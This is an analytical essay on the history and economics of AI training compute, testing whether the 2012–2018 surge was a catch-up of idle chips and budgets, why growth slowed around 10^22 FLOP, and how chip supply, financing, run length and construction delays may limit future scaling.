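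Training for longer is the only source of growth that needs no additional hardware. A laboratory that trains for a month instead of a week gets four times the computation from the chips it already has, but it can't use them for anything else during that month. In this limited sense, the fivefold increase in run length between 2012 and 2016 used capacity that laboratories already owned.

### Did researchers find idle chips or buy new ones?

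Most of the extra chips were new. Nvidia released all the GPUs in the first table, except AlexNet's, after AlexNet won its competition, and Google deployed its first TPUs in 2015. None of the big runs of 2016 and 2017 used hardware that existed in 2012, so the surge cannot have come from switching on machines that had sat unused since then.

Google, for example, moved from using spare machines to buying new hardware. According to Jouppi and colleagues, Google discussed putting GPUs or custom chips in its data centres as early as 2006, but decided against it because the few programs that could use them could run "virtually for free" on the data centres' excess capacity. Google therefore did have idle hardware in this period, which includes 2012, when it trained its network on 16,000 processor cores. In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would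 need twice as many data centres to run its neural networks for speech recognition. It bought GPUs for training and rushed to build the TPU for inference, which took 15 months.

AlphaGo Zero is the strongest example in favour of the hardware overhang explanation. Its self-play ran on a type of chip that Google had built to serve products, so DeepMind could use inference hardware for training as soon as it had a suitable method. That fits the definition of unused capacity, but the chips do not seem to have been idle. According to the American Go Association (2017), Hassabis said DeepMind stopped the run before finding its limits because "we needed the computers for something else". David Silver, who led the research, gave a similar explanation in a public question-and-answer session, attributing the 40-day limit to people, resources and priorities.

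Buying new chips arguably still counts as using spare capacity if the factories were already making plenty. Neural Architecture Search's 800 GPUs were about 4% of the number in the Titan supercomputer, and a buyer of that size could order them without waiting for Nvidia to expand production. Renting makes the distinction between new chips and spare capacity even less clear, because a customer may be paying for a chip that would otherwise sit unused. But for most of the surge, renting on this scale was barely an option. Jouppi and colleagues mention K80s as the choice for new cloud services as late as September 2016, a month before Xception appeared.

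Chips were already abundant in 2012, so supply does not explain why laboratories had not bought more of them sooner. According to OpenAI, researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. The evidence fits this account well, since each new method made a larger purchase worthwhile and the purchases were small for the buyers. OpenAI believed the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 had cost less than $10 million.

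The surge therefore drew mainly on unused budget, which spare supply made easy to spend. Apart from Google's excess data-centre capacity and the TPUs DeepMind borrowed from other work, there is little sign that researchers found large numbers of idle chips. Even the $35 million Hassabis mentioned was about 0.2% of the $16.6 billion Google's parent company spent on research and development in 2017.

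## Did growth slow because the unused capacity ran out?

If the surge was a catch-up, growth may have slowed around 2018 because developers had caught up with the available compute. Epoch AI suggested this in 2024 as "one plausible story". In this account, machine learning experiments from 2010 to 2018 were small relative to the compute available. Developers realised they could scale up deep learning with good results, and they did so on small but rapidly growing GPU clusters. Going beyond about 10^22 FLOP then required large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed. Epoch AI said it was "not confident" in this explanation and did not have enough information to tell what had caused the slowdown.

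The hypothesis takes up one paragraph of a short article, but it has testable consequences. Growth should slow when training runs reach a certain size, whatever the year. In a field that starts with small models, training compute should grow quickly until it reaches the frontier, then slow down. Once the unused capacity runs out, training compute should grow only as fast as budgets, chip performance and run length allow.

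### A ceiling near 10^22 FLOP

The largest training runs fit a threshold of 10^22 FLOP surprisingly well. In the three years after Google's translation system, three more models in Epoch AI's table, ResNeXt-101 and the language models XLNet and RoBERTa, came within a factor of two of that threshold without passing it. The first model to exceed it came in September 2019.

The compute level at which growth slowed is much easier to estimate than the date, because the record for training compute barely rose during the years when the slowdown could have begun. Almost any date in that range therefore gives the same threshold.

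Whether 10^22 FLOP really required a large cluster depends on the chips. For a run of one month at 30% utilisation:

| Chip | Teraflop/s per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPU used for Neural Architecture Search, 2016 | 4.2 | 3,100 |
| Average chip in 2018, 32-bit numbers | 9.4 | 1,400 |
| Nvidia V100, 16-bit numbers | 125 | 100 |

The cluster in the first row is nearly four times the size of the one used for the biggest GPU run of 2016, while the cluster in the last row would have been modest even that year. According to Epoch AI's documentation, developers typically trained in 32-bit arithmetic before 2019. Those who did faced a real obstacle near 10^22 FLOP, which mostly disappeared for developers who could use the V100's 16-bit speed. The timing suggests that 16-bit training helped, since runs began to exceed that level in 2019, but few training runs get the full benefit of the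 faster format.

The threshold is therefore better understood as a number of chips, and the FLOP it corresponds to rises as chips improve. This explains why Epoch AI's later analysis, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, gives a figure well above 10^22 FLOP. It reports that developers have long been able to rent hundreds or low thousands of GPUs with almost no wait, enough for runs of about 10^24 FLOP. That estimate assumes about 1,000 H100s, a much newer chip, running for two months. A thousand average chips from 2018, working in 32-bit arithmetic for the same two months, would have performed only about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

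A developer that needed more hardware than it could rent or borrow had to buy a whole cluster up front. At the price per operation that Google paid for its translation system, a run of 10^22 FLOP would have used up about $430,000 worth of hardware. That price spreads the cost of the hardware over two years of use, so a company that bought a cluster to finish the run in a month would have needed about 24 times as much, or roughly $10 million. It could use the machines for other things afterwards, but somebody had to approve the purchase first. This upfront expense seems the most convincing way to read "large dedicated clusters" as an obstacle.

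### Language, images and proteins

Growth in training compute at the overall frontier slowed only once, so that slowdown can't show whether the level of compute or the date mattered. Comparing individual fields can help, because they reached the same levels in different years.

The growth in language models' training compute does not support a fixed ceiling at 10^22 FLOP. Nvidia's Megatron-BERT used 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP in September 2019. Google's Meena used five times as much four months later, and by May 2020 GPT-3 had used nearly three times as much as Meena. Growth in compute for the ten largest language models slowed only around mid-2020, when the largest training run had used about 30 times the proposed ceiling.

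The largest language models had by then reached the overall frontier, as the hypothesis predicts. This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because once the largest language models are also the largest models of any kind, the two groups have to grow at the same rate. The frontier could still have sped up at that point, but it did not return to its old pace, which is modest evidence for a real limit.

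Epoch AI's table allows a similar comparison for image recognition and for biology, where most of the large models learn from protein sequences:

| Field | Fast phase | Growth per year | Slower phase | Growth per year | Level at the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, 2012–2018 | 5.8 times | ResNeXt-101 to ViT-22B, 2018–2023 | 1.9 times | 9 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Language | GPT-1 to GPT-3, 2018–2020 | 130 times | GPT-3 to Grok 4, 2020–2025 | 4.2 times | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
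| Biology | DeepLoc to ProtBERT-BFD, 2017–2021 | 18 times | ProtBERT-BFD to ESM3, 2021–2024 | 2.9 times | 4 × 10^22 FLOP |

Each rate comes from two models chosen with hindsight, so the exact values mean little. Compute clearly grew fast and then more slowly in all three fields, but the slowdown came at different levels of compute and in different years. Growth slowed at the frontier for image and language models, but well below it for biology models. ProtBERT-BFD used an eighth as much compute as GPT-3, which had come out a year earlier.

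Image recognition is the difficult case for the hypothesis. Growth in its training compute fell sharply after 2018, at almost exactly the proposed threshold, and never recovered. But larger clusters existed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a month after ViT-22B, and had trained it with 110 times as much compute. A shortage of capacity can't explain why image networks stayed so far behind. Researchers may have had less to gain from larger image networks, or may have moved to models that handle both text and images.

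This suggests another reason for the lull before September 2019. Image recognition had accounted for much of the surge but was slowing down, while Transformer language models were still growing from a small base. A gap between one field's catch-up and the next would look like a slowdown across the whole frontier, even if chips were plentiful.

### Did the machines run out?

Since 2018, training compute has grown in line with its inputs. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips, their speed and the training time for frontier models and found that the product grew 4.27-fold a year, against 4.17-fold for training compute. This agreement is a check on the data, but it can't show whether growth slowed because the unused capacity ran out. Training compute is the product of those three quantities and utilisation, so the two growth rates would have matched during the surge as well.

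A better test compares the largest runs with the machines that developers owned. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The performance required by the largest training runs grew 3.4-fold a year, while the performance of the leading company-owned machines grew 3.0-fold, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Runs also lengthened about 1.4-fold a year. Combined with 3.0-fold growth in machine performance, this gives 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute, which is the rate after the bend. If the largest runs had caught up with the available hardware, we would expect them to grow in step with it.

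The same comparison shows that capacity had not run out. Throughout the period, the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed. Developers used some of that margin for experiments, which the comparison leaves out, but it is hard to say that a tenfold margin was exhausted. The comparison is consistent only with a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which the largest run's share of the hardware stopped rising well before it reached its maximum.

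Government machines complicate even that version. In January 2019, the leading AI supercomputer was Summit at Oak Ridge, with 27,648 V100s. Assuming 30% utilisation for Summit and for xAI's Colossus, and using the earlier estimate for Titan:

| Largest machine | Training run | Time the machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, November 2012 | AlexNet | 28 seconds |
| Summit, January 2019 | ResNeXt-101 | 2.3 hours |
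| Colossus, March 2025 | Grok 3 | 68 days |

The time rose 300-fold between the first two rows and 700-fold between the last two. The way the rise divides between the two periods is partly due to the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, at the average chip speed of 2018, ResNeXt-101 would have taken Summit about 31 hours, and more of the rise would fall before 2019. Even then, the largest run's share of the largest machine rose another 50-fold after growth slowed.

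Pilz and colleagues point out that governments built the big machines of 2017 and 2018 for science, so they may not be comparable with later ones. That is a fair reason to leave out Summit in 2019, but it also applies to Titan in 2012. If scientific supercomputers count, plenty of capacity was still unused when growth slowed. Otherwise, there was much less unused capacity in 2012 than the Titan comparison suggests, and the hypothesis has to rely on chips that AI developers could buy, rent or borrow.

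More recent figures also make it hard to treat unused capacity as something that runs out only once. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI also found that final training runs took up a minority of the compute used for research and development at three AI developers. In its analysis of lead times, it estimated that OpenAI's total compute was growing only 2.2-fold a year. But it thought leading developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share. That would be a small catch-up of the same kind as the one that supposedly ended seven years earlier.

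### Other explanations for the slowdown

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues tried to explain a slightly different slowdown, in which training compute doubled every ten months for large-scale models but every six months overall. They suggested four possible causes: a chip shortage, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets, and large models that companies had not made public. The AlphaGo systems and doubts about the value of larger models are two other possible explanations.

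AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero account for some of the apparent slowdown. Sevilla and colleagues found that without them, the compute used by record-setting models doubled every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022, almost the same as the 7.2 months for 2009 to 2016. Each period has fewer than ten models, so this is weak evidence that the growth rate stayed the same. In Epoch AI's larger sample of frontier models, a bent trend line fits clearly better than a straight one even without the two systems, though including them raises its statistical advantage from 21 points to 38.

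Unpublished models could explain the slowdown alone only if they were implausibly large. If frontier compute had grown 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold from January 2018 to the end of May 2024, it would have ended up about 24 times higher. Someone would have to have secretly trained a model with 24 times the compute of Gemini Ultra, the largest known model at the time. That is about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice what Grok 4 used in July 2025. Companies have become more secretive since GPT-3, which could hide some recent growth but does not explain a change around 2018.

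The chip shortage lasted from 2020 to 2022, too late to explain the slowdown, but it does match a later pause. GPT-3's record for training compute stood until August 2021, when Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a language model from AI21 Labs, exceeded it by only a fifth. In 2021, GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price, and Nvidia reportedly struggled to supply its newest chips. Sevilla and colleagues quote an analyst who said that customers now had to queue for GPUs, whereas previously "they were just sitting there". This anecdote is about ordinary users of cloud services, but it suggests that some chips were still idle well after growth had slowed. The shortage is also not entirely separate from the overhang explanation, because a shortage on this scale would hardly have mattered in 2012, when a laboratory needed two graphics cards.

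Much the same applies to the difficulty of building clusters. Data parallelism stops working when the model outgrows a single chip's memory. Engineers then have to place different layers on different chips and keep them all busy. Lohn notes that models with well over a billion parameters often do not fit on a single GPU. Developers reached that size in 2019 with GPT-2. Mistakes in large runs are also expensive to fix. OpenAI found a bug in its filtering of GPT-3's training data only after training, and could not afford to retrain the model.

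The models that broke the 10^22 FLOP record in September 2019 came from Nvidia's Megatron project, which aimed to split language models across chips. The timing fits the idea that difficulty splitting models had limited training runs. But the first of these models to pass 10^22 FLOP had only 1.2 billion parameters, while the 8.3-billion-parameter version used slightly less than 10^22. Splitting models was therefore probably not the only difficulty holding runs back.

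If budgets limited growth in 2018, the limit was what managers would approve, because companies could still have afforded much larger training runs. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn's brief, argued in a 2022 report that growth could not continue at the old rate, partly because of the cost of training and the limited supply of AI chips. They thought a slowdown might already have begun. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that Google's T5 language model project of 2019 cost about $10 million in cloud computing. A research team may well have needed special approval to spend that much, but it was a small sum for Google. The government had paid far more for Summit, which Pilz and colleagues estimate cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars.

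Limits on budgets and cluster building are therefore largely compatible with the overhang account, since developers meet them when easy growth ends. While runs are small, teams can expand them using spare machines and ordinary research budgets. Larger runs require new equipment, specialist engineers and a decision from senior management. "Running out of unused capacity" is too narrow a description, because most of what ran out was probably money and know-how that teams could use without asking for more.

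### Scaling laws and the willingness to pay

Managers might also have held back because nobody could tell them what a much larger model would be worth. Scaling laws partly solved this problem. They are equations, usually power laws, that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. In the simplest form, with C for training compute and L for loss, a measure of the model's error:

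L = a × C^(−b)

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−b), so a plot of loss against compute is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A developer can train several small models, fit a line to their losses, and extend it to estimate the loss of a model that would cost a thousand times more. Lohn stresses the benefit to funders, who can predict some of a model's abilities before they pay for it, although not every ability follows such a law.

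Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known scaling laws for language models in 2020, and Kaplan also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. Predictions from these laws plausibly helped justify a training run of GPT-3's size.

The dates fit poorly, however, with the idea that uncertainty about returns caused the slowdown. Compute grew fastest between 2012 and 2018, when developers had less evidence about scaling. Growth then resumed in September 2019, before the 2020 papers. If doubt had been the main cause, frontier compute should have returned to roughly its old pace of growth once the papers appeared, but compute for the largest language models began growing more slowly at about that time.

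The explanation works better if doubt about the results matters more as runs become more expensive. A team can try a $10,000 run to see what happens, but it has to justify spending $10 million on a cluster. In its lead-time analysis, Epoch AI expects investors facing uncertain returns to scale up perhaps tenfold at a time, checking the results before committing more. Scaling laws make those steps easier to plan, but they also quantify the diminishing returns. Using OpenAI's published curve for programming problems, Lohn estimated that raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million would increase the success rate from 64% to 74%, and that a trillion-dollar model would reach only 91%, a rate developers had already exceeded by using GPT-4 more cleverly.

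### What the data cannot separate

Several of these causes probably operated together, and the frontier data are too sparse to show how much each contributed. The uncertain date of the slowdown makes this especially hard. Even the 80% interval for the bent line spans almost three years, which includes the V100, the fading of image recognition, the first large Transformers and the software for splitting models. In Epoch AI's alternative fit, which allows a sudden jump in the level of compute, the 90% interval for the break runs from September 2014 to June 2020.

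Nobody has a good record of the unused capacity. Pilz and colleagues considered their data from before 2019 too limited for a trend, and they estimate that even their later data cover only 10–20% of AI supercomputer capacity. They have little information on Google's TPUs, which the company rarely discusses in detail. Counting the chips that Google and a few other companies owned each year from 2012 to 2019, and the share that their largest training runs used, would test Epoch AI's explanation better than another regression on training compute. If that share rose steeply and then levelled off around 2018, the explanation would be largely right.

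## How long can a catch-up last before spending limits it?

A catch-up ends when use reaches what is available. How long that takes depends on the size of the gap at the start and on how much faster use grows than supply. Suppose the largest training run starts with 1/G of what it could have. Each year its use multiplies by u and the available amount multiplies by a. The two meet after t years, when u^t = G × a^t, which gives:

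duration = log G / (log u − log a)

The formula works for either chips or money. AlexNet's two cards cost about $1,000, and the largest runs of 2018 used hardware worth perhaps $5 million (OpenAI put the figure below $10 million). That is a 5,000-fold increase, or 3.7 orders of magnitude. Carey calculated in 2018 that the cost of the largest runs was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, with a fixed ceiling of $5 million, the catch-up would take between four and five years and end in late 2016 or 2017, shortly before growth appears to have slowed.

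The agreement proves very little, because the reasoning is circular. Nobody in 2012 named $5 million as the limit. It is simply what developers were spending when growth slowed, and Carey's rate comes from the same episode. A real prediction needs a ceiling that someone could have named in advance. Here are some candidates, all with Carey's growth rate:

| Ceiling for one run's hardware | Amount | Catch-up ends |
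|---|---|---|
| Google's 16,000-core equipment of 2012 | $1 million | 2016 |
| Largest runs of 2018 | $5 million | Late 2016 to late 2017 |
| Contract for the Titan supercomputer | $97 million | Mid-2018 to late 2019 |
| Yearly research budget of a technology giant | $20 billion | End of 2020 to late 2022 |

The highest ceiling is 20,000 times the lowest, but it delays the end of the catch-up by only about five or six years. A tenfold error in the gap shifts the end date by little more than a year. Errors in the growth rates matter more, especially when u and a are close together, because the formula divides by the difference between their logarithms.

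A test based on chips is slightly fairer, since anyone could have measured Titan in 2012. In the time AlexNet took to train, Titan could have done 17,000 times as much arithmetic as the training used. Training compute then grew 5.8-fold a year up to ResNeXt-101. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the world's fastest supercomputer improved 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023. At those rates, the catch-up would have lasted seven years, until autumn 2019. That is just after the 80% interval for the bend in Epoch AI's data, so growth probably slowed before training runs could have filled the largest machine.

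### Forecasts of when the money would run out

Carey used the same arithmetic to project forward from July 2018, starting from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. Carey set the private spending ceiling at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year, and the government ceiling at $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP. The government figure was based on the Manhattan Project, which had cost about 1% of GDP, and NASA, which had received about 0.5% at the height of the Apollo programme.

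Companies could then keep up with the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the US government for five or six. If new types of chip made computation a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last another three or four years. Carey's overall range is therefore 3.5 to 10 years, which puts the end of the trend between early 2022 and 2028. For the trend to continue beyond about a decade, the economy would have to grow tenfold or more every year.

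Carey called these figures upper bounds and allowed that the trend might stop sooner, for instance if AI research proved less useful than expected. It did stop sooner, with growth slowing at around the time Carey was writing, when the largest run cost a tiny fraction of either figure. The figures were reasonable estimates of what a company or a government could pay, but poor guides to what anyone was willing to pay for one training run in 2018.

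At Carey's endpoint, in early 2022, a training run on the old trend would have cost $20 billion and used about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra reached almost that size in 2026, about four years later. At 30% utilisation, 10^27 FLOP takes about 940 million hours on an Nvidia H100. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for a similar chip, which would put the cost between $1.4 billion and $2.8 billion, roughly a tenth of the $20 billion on the old trend.

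*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), the CSET report that predicted a slowdown, used more detailed prices. At the time, Google rented out its TPUs for about $450 per petaflop/s-day, assuming full utilisation. At that price, the largest training run on OpenAI's trend line would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, by October 2022, the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and US GDP by June 2026.

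Cheaper chips would hardly extend the catch-up. If the computation that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the run's cost would reach US GDP in November 2026 instead of June, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. These price improvements amount to only 1.2- or 1.4-fold a year, against a tenfold yearly increase in compute, so they change the denominator of the duration formula very little.

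The supply of chips would have limited the trend at about the same time. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI accelerators reached data centres each year, a figure they considered too high. By the end of 2025, a single training run on the trend line would have needed every accelerator in every data centre for three years. Even a tenfold error in the supply estimate would move that date by only a year.

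They correctly concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest and that growth would "probably slow rather than end abruptly". They also expected researchers to move away from ever-larger runs towards better algorithms and models built for particular tasks. Algorithms did improve, but the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel drew a more general lesson from OpenAI's chart, which was that people should expect AI progress to slow down fairly soon and should expect to be "underwhelmed" by how far it has come when it does. Many readers had instead taken the chart as a sign that very capable AI would arrive sooner. Garfinkel pointed out that the progress of those years was already known, so if it had taken far more computation than people realised, each increase in computation must have produced less progress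 than they thought. An input that grows faster also reaches its limit sooner. Garfinkel noted that in other fields, rapidly rising research spending usually counts as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend exponentially more on research while the pace of new discoveries stays the same.

The point about sustainability holds up well, especially if the surge was a catch-up, because a stock of unused resources can only be used up once. The point about returns is also logically sound, but it leaves open whether the next tenfold increase is worth buying, which depends on what customers will pay for the result. Models that needed enormous increases in compute to improve turned out to be worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Garfinkel allowed for such an exception, in which computing power crosses a threshold that makes AI much more useful, but thought it very hard to argue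 for convincingly in advance.

### A ceiling that moves

All these calculations assume that the spending limit is fixed or nearly so. A research group's budget is fixed in any one year, but a successful model raises the next budget. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for better infrastructure, the infrastructure produces more capable systems, and those systems attract users and more investment.

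Once spending on training has caught up with the budget, the two grow together, and:

growth in training compute = growth in budget × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year and that the performance a dollar buys has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. If budgets stopped growing, training compute could still grow about 1.5-fold a year as chips improved. A spending limit would therefore slow growth, and the largest runs would shrink only if spending fell faster than chips improved.

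AI companies' budgets have grown because their revenue has grown. OpenAI's yearly revenue, extrapolated from recent months, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

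Lenders can raise the spending limit before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this worked for Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in debt, about $34.5 billion of it for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt.

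Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. The difference in rates overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the protected lenders also get repaid first. But some investors lent without the promise, which is better evidence of confidence in Anthropic. In 2012, nobody would have lent against the future earnings of an image-recognition network.

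A catch-up can last much longer if budgets keep growing. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's training run cost $2 billion, that budget is 25 times the cost of the run. With costs rising 3.5-fold a year, a single run would take up a fixed $50 billion budget after 2.6 years. If the budget kept tripling every year, as it has recently, that would take 21 years. No company's budget can triple every year for that long, so the length of the catch-up depends on when budget growth slows.

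Some signs suggest this point may be near. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Spending on AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of US GDP early in the year, twice its previous share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A company can spend more than it earns for a while by borrowing, but its lenders can then influence how fast it grows.

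It is unclear whether money or hardware is currently the tighter limit. The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck, citing a projection that would require nearly $7 trillion of investment by 2030. Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic deals that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The market in 2026 supports Epoch AI's view for now. In April, *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that leading laboratories feared they had bought too little computing power, only months after widespread talk of a bubble. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30%, which would not have happened if buyers had been short of money.

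### Who uses the world's AI chips in 2026?

The leading developers are catching up again. They began with a small share of the world's AI chips, and that share is rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so perhaps 16 million were running by then, or 12 million if the delay was longer. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the running capacity.

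Later estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cover five developers:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
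| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. The share could range from 31% to 51% depending on the installation delay, and the wide intervals around the estimates add further uncertainty. Much of the rest runs smaller companies' models, the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram, and other work for cloud customers.

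The largest training runs use a small fraction of the world's AI chips. If GPT-6 Astra's run lasted three months at 40% utilisation, it needed about 320,000 H100-equivalents. That is 2% of the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 and 18% of OpenAI's.

The duration formula gives the time until each share would reach 100%:

| Share | Start | Growth in use | Growth in supply | Years to 100% |
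|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, of world compute | 20% | 4 times | 3 times | 5.6 |
| The same, with slower chip supply | 20% | 4 times | 2.5 times | 3.4 |
| Five developers, of world compute | 38% | 4 times | 3 times | 3.4 |
| The same, with slower chip supply | 38% | 4 times | 2.5 times | 2.1 |
| Largest run, of world compute | 2% | 5 times | 2.5 times | 5.6 |
| Largest run, of OpenAI's compute | 18% | 5 times | 4 times | 7.6 |
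| The same, with slower growth at OpenAI | 18% | 5 times | 3 times | 3.3 |

The first row uses Epoch AI's illustration, in which the two companies reach about 80% within five years. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. The slower supply figure is based on newly sold chips, whose combined computing power has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate.

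None of these shares can reach 100% in practice. Other users have long contracts and would outbid an AI developer for some of the chips, and a developer that gave its whole fleet to one run would have nothing left to serve customers or test ideas. If the largest run could take at most half of OpenAI's compute, the estimate in the last row would fall from 3.3 years to two. Counting from the end of 2025, most of the estimates have this catch-up ending between 2028 and 2031. The range is wide because the growth rates are so close together that small changes in them can move the end date by years. In the first row, reducing the growth in chip supply from threefold to 2.5-fold a year shortens the estimate by more than two years.

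Developers can also make training runs larger by reallocating compute they already have. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. Raising OpenAI's share from about 10% to 50% would allow a run five times as large with no new chips. But developers use experiments to decide what goes into the final run, so moving compute away from them could make the larger run a worse investment.

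AI developers are already renting chips from each other. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as GPT-6 Astra's run would have needed. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) attributes the deal to xAI's inability to use the site. The capacity was unused, as in 2012, but using it now costs billions of dollars.

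Newman also describes a larger overhang behind the growth since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, and could switch production to AI chips. On this view, manufacturers had their own catch-up. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. That slowdown is roughly what one would expect once the easiest production had switched. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

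Newman's claim that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022 is harder to accept. Epoch AI has estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about 170-fold by May 2026. Newman's figure may be based on a count of only the chips sold since 2022, which would start close to zero and exaggerate the growth.

When developers can no longer increase their share of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows. To keep it growing fourfold a year, with chips improving 1.49-fold a year, total spending on chips and data centres would have to rise 2.7-fold a year. From Epoch AI's suggested starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, more than a fifth of current US GDP. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow this fast only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Otherwise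 growth in compute would slow, although even constant spending would keep adding to the stock of chips for years.

### Longer training runs

Training times cannot keep growing 1.4-fold a year indefinitely, because a very long run ties a developer to old chips and old methods.

The best length follows from a simple trade-off. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and starts training L years before it. A longer run does more computation, in proportion to L. But an earlier start means worse chips and algorithms. If the two together improve g-fold a year, the value of the run is proportional to:

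L × g^(−L)

This is greatest when L = 1 / ln g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, so g, their product, is about 4. The best training length is then 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the rates, Epoch AI gives a range of about six to 14 months. If the current trend continues, training times would reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

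The faster AI improves, the shorter the best run becomes. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, g would be 13.5 and the limit would fall below five months. A developer can weaken the effect by adding new chips halfway through a run, which Epoch AI considers possible with some engineering effort.

Without longer runs, fivefold growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold. To make up the difference, developers would have to add chips faster, which would use up their share of the world's supply sooner.

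### Power and construction

In 2012 a laboratory could buy a hundred times as many chips as AlexNet used without anybody having to build anything. Epoch AI estimates how the wait grows with the amount a developer invests in compute:

| Investment in compute | What takes the time | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | Half a year |
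| About $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

The whole 2012–2018 surge took place in the first row. Each tenfold increase in investment now adds roughly a year of waiting, so investors who want to see results before paying for the next step must wait longer each time. Epoch AI calculated that a trillion-dollar cluster, due around 2030 on the existing trend, would arrive around 2035 instead.

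So far construction has gone faster than this suggests. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Epoch AI had used spending figures to estimate growth of 2.2-fold a year in OpenAI's compute, but the company's later disclosures of its electrical capacity pointed to fourfold growth in 2025. Some of that gap exists because newer chips do more computation per dollar. Nobody has yet had to wait for a $300 billion chip factory, so the estimated delays could still prove right for larger projects.

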